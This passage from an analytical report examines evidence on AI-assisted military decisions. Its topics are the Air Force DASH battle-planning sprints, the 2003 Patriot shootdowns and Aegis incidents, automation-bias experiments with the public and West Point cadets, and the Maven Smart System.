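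Some evidence suggests that a less accurate partner can still improve a forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system, describes the system as less accurate than heavily traded prediction markets but "diversifying" to them, meaning that combining the two forecasts could improve on the market's alone. A person who is slightly less accurate than the best AI could help in the same way if the two make different errors.

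Metaculus's professional forecasters can use language models themselves, as *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) notes, so its results partly compare bots alone with people using AI tools. The people's lead has nearly vanished. Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the best approach is to combine superforecasters with AI. That may be right, and Metaculus could easily test it. It already has forecasts from professionals and bots on the same questions, and could score a weighted average of the two against the bots alone.

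### From many forecasts to one urgent judgment

A forecasting tournament can give the same questions to people, a machine and the two together, then score all three against what happened. In the Bundeswehr experiment on document analysis, by contrast, the researchers had to treat seven analysts' answers as the truth.

Comparing forecasters' accuracy also requires many questions. Suppose a type of event happens 80% of the time, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 70%. The second forecaster still scores better whenever the event doesn't happen. It takes about 250 independent questions for the expected gap between their scores to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

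A commander who is told there is an 80% chance of an attack tonight sees only one outcome, so the estimate may have been sound even if no attack comes. If the commander reinforced the border and the enemy called off the attack in response, the warning changed the result and nobody can score the original forecast.

A low average error is also less reassuring when one mistake can be disastrous. SAGE's models could make a few terrible forecasts among 153 questions and still come close to the best human combination in average accuracy. SAGE's weighting is a bad fit for urgent warnings too. It gives the machine most of the weight when only one or two people have time to answer, yet Benjamin and colleagues consider such models ill-suited to rare events with little history.

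An agency can still evaluate the procedure behind an urgent judgment by making the same three-way comparison on many past or simulated alerts, under realistic time limits, and reporting the worst errors as well as the average. A commander could use the scores to judge how far to trust the procedure, provided that the current alert resembles those tested.

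## The US Air Force's battle-planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force tried AI tools on urgent decisions in three simulated battles in Las Vegas. It called the experiments DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The users were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. In each two-week sprint, software teams wrote a tool for the battle managers and tested it with them. Most of the teams came from companies that the Air Force did not name.

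The Air Force divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each sprint took one of them. Suppose an enemy radar appears. DASH 1 dealt with what the Air Force could do about it, such as jam it, bomb it or fly around it. DASH 2 dealt with which aircraft and weapon should do the job. DASH 3 added the tankers, escorts and timing that turn the choice into a full course of action. The tools included language models, data platforms built on AI agents, and other machine-learning software, according to the Turkish newspaper article Ekonomim's *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*

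### The published results

DASH 1 took place in April 2025, with four company teams, one Air Force team, and battle managers from the US and Canada. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, by an Air Force public affairs writer (Henley, 2025), describes its design. The battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. With the software, their average decision time fell by a factor of seven. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working without it, and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par" with people's.

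Everyone did the unaided run first, so practice may have contributed to the seven-fold gain in speed, though it is unlikely to explain all of it. The results are fair evidence that the tools made people faster, but they do not show whether people's decisions improved, because the figures on valid solutions and errors are for the software's output.

Six company teams and one Air Force team took part in DASH 2 in July. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, offered 30 times more options than people working alone, and was again about as accurate as they were. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley writes that the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools, but the published numbers cover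 only the tools' output. The closest evidence of how people performed with the tools is one airman's recollection, in DefenseScoop, that matching weapons to a target took about ten minutes without them and much less with them.

DASH 3 followed in September, again with seven teams, and included operators from the US, Canada and Britain. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force group behind the experiments, reports that the tools made recommendations up to 90% faster than traditional methods and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

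| Experiment | Result | Whose performance |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Decision time cut to a seventh | People with tools |
| DASH 1 | Over twice as many problems answered, three times as many valid solutions | Software |
| DASH 2 | Under ten seconds, 30 times more options, accuracy on par with people | Software |
| DASH 3 | Up to 90% faster | Software |
| DASH 3 | 97% of plans viable | Best software tool |

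People did work with the tools in DASH 3. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point. But Henley gives no score for the plans that people finished with the software's help, the most important measure in an experiment on human-machine teaming. Without it, DASH 3 cannot show augmentation or synergy.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

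In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force in Ohlund's group, told reporters that the software in DASH 2 had generated ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while people had needed about 16 minutes for three (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). But not all of the software's plans were completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. He said two weeks was too short to build in all the checks.

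The headline's word "hallucinations" is misleading here, because the weapon was real and the software left out a fact that determines whether it will work. An officer would quickly spot an invented weapon but could easily miss an unsuitable one on a plausible list.

Claude's remarks are compatible with the official claim that the software was about as accurate as people, because people also produce plans that would fail. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and estimated that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

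The claims about speed and volume are harder to reconcile. Ohlund said the machines were 16 times faster, but the times Claude reported make them 120 times faster, and Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference by counting plans per second. Claude's figures of ten plans against three are also far from a thirty-fold increase. The two officers may have been describing different tools or counting different things as a solution. The Air Force has not published definitions that would explain the discrepancies.

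The best tool in DASH 3 reached 97%, but this does not show that developers had fixed the software. DASH 3 tested a different planning task, and Claude's example concerned weather, which the simulation could not fully represent. The organisers introduced weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could therefore have scored 97% and still have chosen an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

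### Reading the 97%

Quoting only the best of several tools' scores makes the software look better than it is. Suppose seven equally good tools each produce valid plans 80% of the time, and each is scored on 30 plans. The best score would average about 89% by luck alone. Such luck could not explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, and a buyer has good reason to care about the best tool. But the buyer should retest it on new problems and compare it with the best human crew as well as the typical one. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores or the best crew's.

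In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund described conditions that were also hard for the human operators. The organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled and drifting navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, but the operators often forgot or misremembered it. The company with the winning tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written passages so that its software could use them.

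DASH 3 therefore shows that well-prepared software can beat overloaded people on unfamiliar problems, which is useful to know because a real crisis also overloads people. A fairer test of planning ability would give the human crews the same data in a form as convenient for them as the company's version was for its software. That test might show that some of the tool's advantage came from having easy access to the right missile's range.

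The 97% figure also depends on who judged the plans. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated them, and neither it nor Henley explains who the judges were, what rules they applied or whether they knew which plans came from software. *The Machine Staff*, a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, takes viability to mean that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces. If the judges mainly checked plans against the spreadsheets in the briefing, they were testing what software does best. A plan can meet these limits and still be a poor idea. Trained professionals failed more than half the time, so either the problems were very hard or the judges applied a different standard from the one those professionals normally work to.

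Henley (2026) reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that at a follow-up in May 2026, operators served as "expert evaluators", looking for flaws in the software's logic while its developers sat behind them and made changes. This is a sensible way to build a tool, but people who helped improve it should not also grade it.

The number of plans is also missing. A score of 97% could mean 29 valid plans out of 30 or 2,910 out of 3,000, and the smaller sample would leave much more doubt about the true rate. Henley calls the DASH 3 results initial, and the Air Force does not appear to have published a full method or final analysis since. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

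### From writing plans to checking them

Ohlund argues for producing many plans because a bomber can approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and support needs. If several plans are ready, the commander can switch when the situation changes. The tools can also suggest options that people would overlook. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of sending a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, when a space system might do it without endangering the aircraft. He added that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems. Suggestions for using those systems would therefore help him most, but they would also be the hardest for him to check.

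Checking can easily use up the time the software saves. At Claude's rates, the software produces ten plans in eight seconds, while a crew takes 16 minutes to write three. The crew saves time only if it checks each of the ten plans in less than about 95 seconds. With thirty times as many options, a crew that would have written three plans receives 90, and checking them at a minute each would take an hour and a half.

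At that volume, equal accuracy also means many more flawed solutions. The 6,000 solutions in DASH 2 average 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be flawed. A human team with the same error rate and a thirtieth of the output would produce ten options, three of them flawed.

In practice, a commander would not read all 300. The DASH 2 software ranked its suggestions, so a battle manager could start at the top and stop at the first acceptable plan. With 70% of plans valid, it takes only 1.4 attempts on average to reach a valid one. But the result then depends on the checker. Let $v$ be the share of plans that are valid and $d$ the share of flawed plans that the checker catches. If the checker never rejects a good plan, the share of approved plans that are flawed is

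$$\frac{(1-v)(1-d)}{v+(1-v)(1-d)}.$$

| Valid plans from the software | Checker catches half the flaws | Checker catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 18% of approved plans flawed | 4% |
| 97% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

A better tool helps if it stays that good outside the experiment. But people may then catch a smaller share of its flaws, because they tend to check less carefully when a system is usually right. Assuming that they catch half is not too pessimistic, since the security analysts who saw the software's verdicts in Bono's trial caught little more than half of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared.

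The formula also treats each plan's errors as independent. If each of ten plans had a separate 30% chance of failing, all ten would fail about six times in a million. But software that ignores cloud could put an infrared weapon in every plan, and cloud would then make all ten fail. A long list protects a commander only if the plans would fail for different reasons. Ranking the plans can increase the risk, since a weapon may come first because the software ignored the weather that would stop it working.

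*The Machine Staff* describes the officer's new job as questioning the analysis instead of building it, and warns that officers may trust polished work they cannot easily check. A reviewer has to work out the assumptions that someone who spent 16 minutes on the plan would already know. In DASH 2, the software often gave reasons for its rankings, which made battle managers more confident. In Claude's example, such reasons would help only if they showed that the software had not considered the weather.

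Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favours keeping each use of AI narrow. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people can then check the software's work, because they can have a fairly good intuition of what the answer should look like. This approach suits choosing one weapon for one target. It is harder to apply to the plans in DASH 3, which combined air, space, cyber and naval forces. Nor would it by itself solve the problem of volume, which also arises in real operations with the Pentagon's Maven Smart System.

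### Measuring the whole decision

To find out whether decisions improved, the Air Force would have to time the whole process, from the arrival of a problem to the approval of a plan, including the time spent checking and fixing plans. Judges would then grade the plan the crew chose without knowing where it came from. The simulation could also run that plan and count the targets hit and aircraft lost.

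Organisers should give the same problems to crews without the tool, crews with it, and the software alone, with its top-ranked plan going ahead unreviewed. If the crews with the tool did no better than the unreviewed plan, their checking would have added nothing. Organisers could also plant flaws like Claude's infrared weapon and count how many the crews caught and how many good plans they rejected. Some runs should use incomplete or false data, since a real enemy will set up decoys and fake signals.

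The Air Force has since moved closer to such a test with the May 2026 experiment, which joined the three functions into one process. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking the week before, and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. His comparison covers people using software on a whole tasking, but it is one crew's account after a week of practice and addresses only speed. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

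Another DASH, in July 2026, compared runs with and without the companies' tools, and the Air Force's researchers analysed the operators' workload. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes the laboratory's lead for the experiment as saying that a well-designed team can free up an operator's "cognitive resources", but gives no figures. If battle managers used those resources to check plans, the laboratory's records of the two sets of runs might show whether they caught more of the bad ones.

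## Aircraft identification: the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and a nine-country experiment

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the crew of a US Army Patriot battery had about one minute to decide whether a track on its radar was an enemy missile. A Patriot battery finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires its own missiles to destroy them. Its computer classified each track using fixed rules and was not AI in today's sense, but like many users of AI tools, the crew had to accept or reject a machine's answer. The crew accepted the computer's classification of the track as a missile and shot down a British Tornado jet. On 2 April, Patriot missiles also shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Three aircrew died in the two incidents.

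### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) presents a British board of inquiry's findings on the first shootdown. The Tornado was returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification query and got no answer. The track met all the computer's criteria, so the crew fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed. The Patriot missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

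The first problem was that the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The second problem was that the battery received no reply identifying the Tornado as friendly. Military aircraft carry a transponder that sends this reply when it receives a coded radio query, a system called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The crew didn't know, because some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the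 codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor too, though the codes would have helped only if the fault had left that mode working.

A headquarters with a wider view might have recognised the aircraft. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach its battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew identify the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

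The Tornado might also have survived if the crew had waited, since the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. The Army had instead trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedure and had not been negligent. The finding about the crew may be fair, but a failed transponder leads to a shootdown only if the software, the rules and the people all treat a missing signal as a sign of an enemy.

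### The F/A-18

The second mistake involved more people. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of the incident. Two F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from central Iraq when a Patriot battery identified one as an Iraqi missile and notified the air defence command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same error and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was protecting. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre ordered two launches, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

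Their agreement was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. Two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same mistake about the same aircraft, and the command centre had learned of the track from the first battery. Intelligence analysts run the same risk of double counting. Central Command's summary doesn't explain what misled the operators, so nobody outside the investigation can tell how far their errors shared a cause. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but gives no details.

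Unlike those who shot down the Tornado, these operators were in contact with one another, but this made things worse because they passed on the wrong classification.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is classified, but in the public summary the board called the system's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

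In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. That is a small error rate, but with so many aircraft flying, it meant two friendly aircraft lost for nine missiles engaged. Tools that sort intelligence reports have the same problem when few of the reports matter.

The board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted identification mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust its software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. To address this last shortfall, the board proposed more operator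 involvement and control, with new software, displays and training.

### What a veto needs

Giving people more control would not have been enough by itself, because they already had some. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) note that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement on a misidentified track.

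The Tornado case shows how little information a person checking a computer's conclusion may have. The Patriot crew could see the symbol on the screen, which showed the computer's conclusion, and that the aircraft had not replied to an identification query. But the computer had already used the missing reply to reach its conclusion, so the crew's check added no new information.

Suppose that a system raises 100 alarms, 80 for missiles and 20 for friendly aircraft, and that the operators can see only the alarm. However sceptical they are, they can't tell which alarms to reject. If they reject a quarter at random, they fire at 60 missiles and 15 friendly aircraft. One target in five is still friendly, and they have let 20 missiles through. Now give them a link to air traffic controllers, who recognise 18 of the 20 friendly aircraft and wrongly clear one missile. The operators then fire at 79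 missiles and only two friendly aircraft. In general,

$$\frac{\text{friendly aircraft fired on}}{\text{missiles fired on}} = \frac{\text{friendly aircraft in the alarms}}{\text{missiles in the alarms}} \times \frac{a_F}{a_M},$$

where $a_F$ is the share of alarms about friendly aircraft that the operators approve, and $a_M$ is the share of alarms about missiles that they approve. Without independent information, the two shares are the same on average, and the veto changes only how often the battery fires.

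That information can come from the crew's own knowledge as well as from another sensor. A crew that knew which anti-radiation missiles Iraq had, and that friendly aircraft were landing nearby, would have had reasons to doubt the computer's classification that were not among its criteria. Waiting can also provide information, because a landing aircraft and an attacking missile soon move differently, but a crew that waits too long may die if the object is a missile. Officers who approve AI-nominated targets, as with Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, also need information that the system doesn't have.

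### The Navy's Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis, which defends ships, has much the same settings as the Army's Patriot. In both systems, operators can identify tracks by hand or let the computer do it. They can also have the computer pick out threats for a person to engage, or let it fire by itself unless someone stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the two services use these settings.

| | Army and Patriot | Navy and Aegis |
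|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Automatic engagement is the default in guidance from 2002 | Prefers decisions by sailors |
| Training | Rote drills, with little exercise of judgment | Warns that the equipment may fail and makes sailors responsible |
| Operator's role | Supervises the system and may only confirm its choice | Several officers and sailors help to identify a track, even in an automatic mode |

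They call the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human. The two approaches differ less than these labels suggest. A 1991 Navy training manual they quote tells sailors to get as many air units as possible onto a contact that does not answer an identification query, which is a way to seek independent information. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Navy crew that followed this rule with a minute to decide might have fired on the Tornado too. Circumstances also differed, since a lone battery without its communications equipment can't easily send an aircraft to look.

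In 1988 the Navy cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The crew would have done better to rely on Aegis. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend.

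In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) treat Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. They write that the crew rejected the system's output, but Kahn's earlier study says only that the crew did not seem to recognise it. The remedy depends on which happened, because a crew that distrusts a correct display needs to trust it more, while one that misreads it under stress may need a clearer display.

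In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding blames the Vincennes and 2003 Patriot shootdowns on the gap between the people who use military software and the contractors who write it. In another Patriot accident, specialists knew that the system lost precision when it ran for too long and had already written a patch. They didn't give the patch priority because they doubted that operators would go so long without a reboot. If Ding is right, training can only partly make up for a system that its developers built without understanding how crews would use it.

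A recent case is another warning against relying on the Navy's approach. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the Navy's investigation of an Aegis cruiser that shot down an American jet over the Red Sea in December 2024. The crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile from Yemen's Houthis. Both aviators ejected and survived, and the cruiser's second missile passed just behind another American jet. The sailors on watch did not know that the cruiser's identification system was not working. Its data link had also been unreliable for weeks, and calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The investigators still found that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. His team had more information than the Patriot crew in Kuwait but did not put it together in time.

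### A nine-country experiment

Inquiries examine only the decisions that ended badly, so none of these cases shows how often people follow wrong advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults, a thousand each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers.

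Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then did ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. After most answers they received a recommendation and could change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied three things about it:

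- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
- whether the adviser had had "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it;
- whether the recommendation was correct.

These made eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, people received no advice and their first answer was final. The main measure was whether people switched their answer after the advice.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using two quiz questions, how much the person had heard about AI, and whether they had programmed or used AI products. In their statistical model, people with the least background switched after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge leads to overconfidence. In their view, people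 who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

Switching does not by itself show over-reliance, because it includes both correcting a mistake on good advice and abandoning a right answer on bad advice. The most experienced people switched less than the beginners, so calling the beginners averse and the experts well calibrated requires evidence of who was right. Some evidence comes from people who had done badly in practice, whose accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

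The high end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to about 0.9, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. Horowitz and Kahn didn't teach anyone about AI, so their curve can't show that a course would change how much people rely on it.

Many participants had good reason to take advice. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin. They didn't know that the recommendations would be wrong about as often as right, and therefore worthless. People who got every practice round right switched answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Participants also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they had less to check the advice against.

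### From the public to officer cadets

Horowitz and Kahn defended using the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and that they had no reason to expect those personnel to do it differently from the public. A public survey can reach thousands of people in several countries and isolate the effect of one change in the advice, but it can't reproduce months of drill, a chain of command or the fear of an incoming missile. The Patriot inquiries suggest that these matter.

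In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public group in 9.0%, but the totals behind these percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public group, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

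The two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of the rounds. These figures are probably misleading, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take them as a sign that aversion is much more common than automation bias. They say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of rounds they analysed is about what one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice. If they did, a cadet whose correct first answer the AI confirmed would count as rejecting its advice simply for not switching.

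The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is better evidence that the public is an imperfect stand-in for military personnel. What protected the cadets is less clear. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest military training and education about AI, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. They were at one American academy in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries in 2022. Neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice once the researchers accounted for the other differences. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI.

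Cadets are not working air defence crews either. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how it should be used. These surveys measured attitudes, which may not match behaviour. The imagery professionals in Hood's experiments relied on AI less than they said.

### What training can add

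Governments often recommend training as a remedy for automation bias. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that asks them to train personnel to understand the limits of their systems. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users, consistent design, and regular reviews of how an organisation uses its systems.

These two experiments give weak support for teaching general AI literacy. Training people to recognise a particular system's false alarms looks more promising, because it can give them information the system lacks. A Patriot crew could practise on recorded tracks of landing aircraft that the computer had labelled as missiles, and learn the signs that usually distinguish them from real missiles. The Army could measure the benefit in a simulator by counting friendly aircraft shot down and real missiles missed,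 with and without the training.

Even a well-trained crew needs information it can check. In the harder rounds of the experiment, participants sometimes could not see a feature they needed in the picture, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin left those rounds out of their measure of automation bias. The decision about the Tornado was more like those rounds than the easier ones.

Several recommendations after 2003 therefore addressed equipment and procedures rather than how much crews trusted the computer. The Defense Science Board called for a repaired identification system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that all aircrews test their transponders with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of transponder failure. Sailors need the same kind of warning about their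 own equipment, but those on watch in the Gettysburg did not have it.

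## Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI platform for finding targets. Its users accept or reject a computer's suggestions, much as Patriot crews do, but they may face thousands of suggestions a day. The platform grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. American drones were filming far more than anyone could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes one case in which five people watched a screen all day and still missed a lot. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, published a book about the project in 2026, and much of what the public knows about Maven comes from her reporting.

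Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran the project day to day, wanted it to do more than filter video. According to *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), he was trying to get better intelligence to the people doing the fighting, and it infuriated him that he had only analogue records of the roadside bombs killing American troops. He pictured a digital map with a white dot for each object of interest, which a user could click to get the object's coordinates and target it.

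Cukor hoped that Google, an early partner, would build the map. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the work (Democracy Now!, *The AI War on Iran*, 2026), and the company did not renew its contract in 2018. Cukor turned to the data-analysis company Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System.

The system then spread quickly. A May 2024 contract was meant to bring it to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). By 2026 every combatant command had it. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a "program of record", a status that brings long-term funding (Reuters report in Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps told its units to give accounts to all authorised personnel (Vincent,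 *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

### How the parts fit together

Suppose an enemy missile launcher is standing beside a wood. Public accounts suggest roughly this sequence:

1. The platform gathers data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Manson puts the number of feeds at 179.
2. Computer-vision models, which developers train on labelled images, find the launcher and draw a yellow box around it. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and areas that troops may not strike.
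3. The map shows the launcher's position alongside whatever the other feeds contain about it. Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic, helps to speed up the steps between a detection and a decision.
4. Another function recommends an aircraft or other weapon for the job.
5. An analyst reviews the detection, and a request to strike goes up the chain of command. If a commander approves it, a unit fires, and analysts record the damage.

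The coloured boxes and the weapon recommendations come from Palantir's public demonstrations, which Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes. Claude's role is the least clear. Manson says language models do not find the targets in the imagery, but public accounts don't explain which later steps the models carry out.

A mistaken detection wastes a few seconds when it only tells an analyst where to look, but it can get someone killed if it becomes a target nomination and nobody catches the mistake.

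Several companies supply the parts.

| Part | Companies named in public |
|---|---|
| Platform and map | Palantir |
| Detection models | Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others; Google and the start-up Clarifai in the early years |
| Language model | Anthropic |
| Choosing, adding and dropping software suppliers | ECS Federal |

### Dependence on suppliers

Maven continued after Google left, and its managers have replaced the makers of its detection models several times. Palantir would be much harder to replace. According to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, the company kept the rights to its core platform, while the government owns the Maven-specific logic built on top. The Pentagon's AI chief says the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" others (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). This is simpler for users but leaves them with fewer alternatives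 if the platform fails or Palantir raises the price.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows another kind of dependence, in which the military relied in combat on a supplier whose conditions it would not accept. By March 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after months of argument over the safety limits on its models, including limits on autonomous weapons. At the same time, American forces were using Anthropic's model Claude in the war against Iran.

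The Pentagon could switch to another company's model, but the replacement might make different mistakes. Users who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would then have to learn where the new model does, possibly during a war. Testing a second model in advance, with the same staff and tasks, would reduce that risk.

### Exercises with soldiers and developers together

The best evidence of how Maven works comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. In 2020 the corps began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study based on interviews and a visit to a development exercise in June 2023, describes how soldiers and software developers improved the system through these exercises.

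Soldiers practised the whole process, from finding possible targets and removing unlawful ones to assigning weapons and firing. They began with simple simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets. The developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so soldiers soon had to use each new version. At least 21 companies took part.

In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and told the developers, who quickly improved it. This is the sort of cooperation that Johnson and Vera want, and it depended on contact between soldiers and developers.

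Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many consider the earlier cell the most efficient in US military history. Even if the true reduction in staff were much less than a hundredfold, it would be remarkable.

However, Probasco doesn't say which measure of performance the two cells matched on, and only one of them was fighting a war, while the other was running exercises. The 20 people also had better sensors and communications than their predecessors, and the count seems to leave out the developers who kept the software working. To isolate Maven's contribution, the corps would have to run the same exercise with and without it.

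The corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged progress by how efficient targeting became, not by whether developers delivered planned features. This kept attention on the soldiers' work. But a cell can become more efficient by approving targets faster, so it also needs to measure how many of those targets were correct.

### How accurate the detections have been

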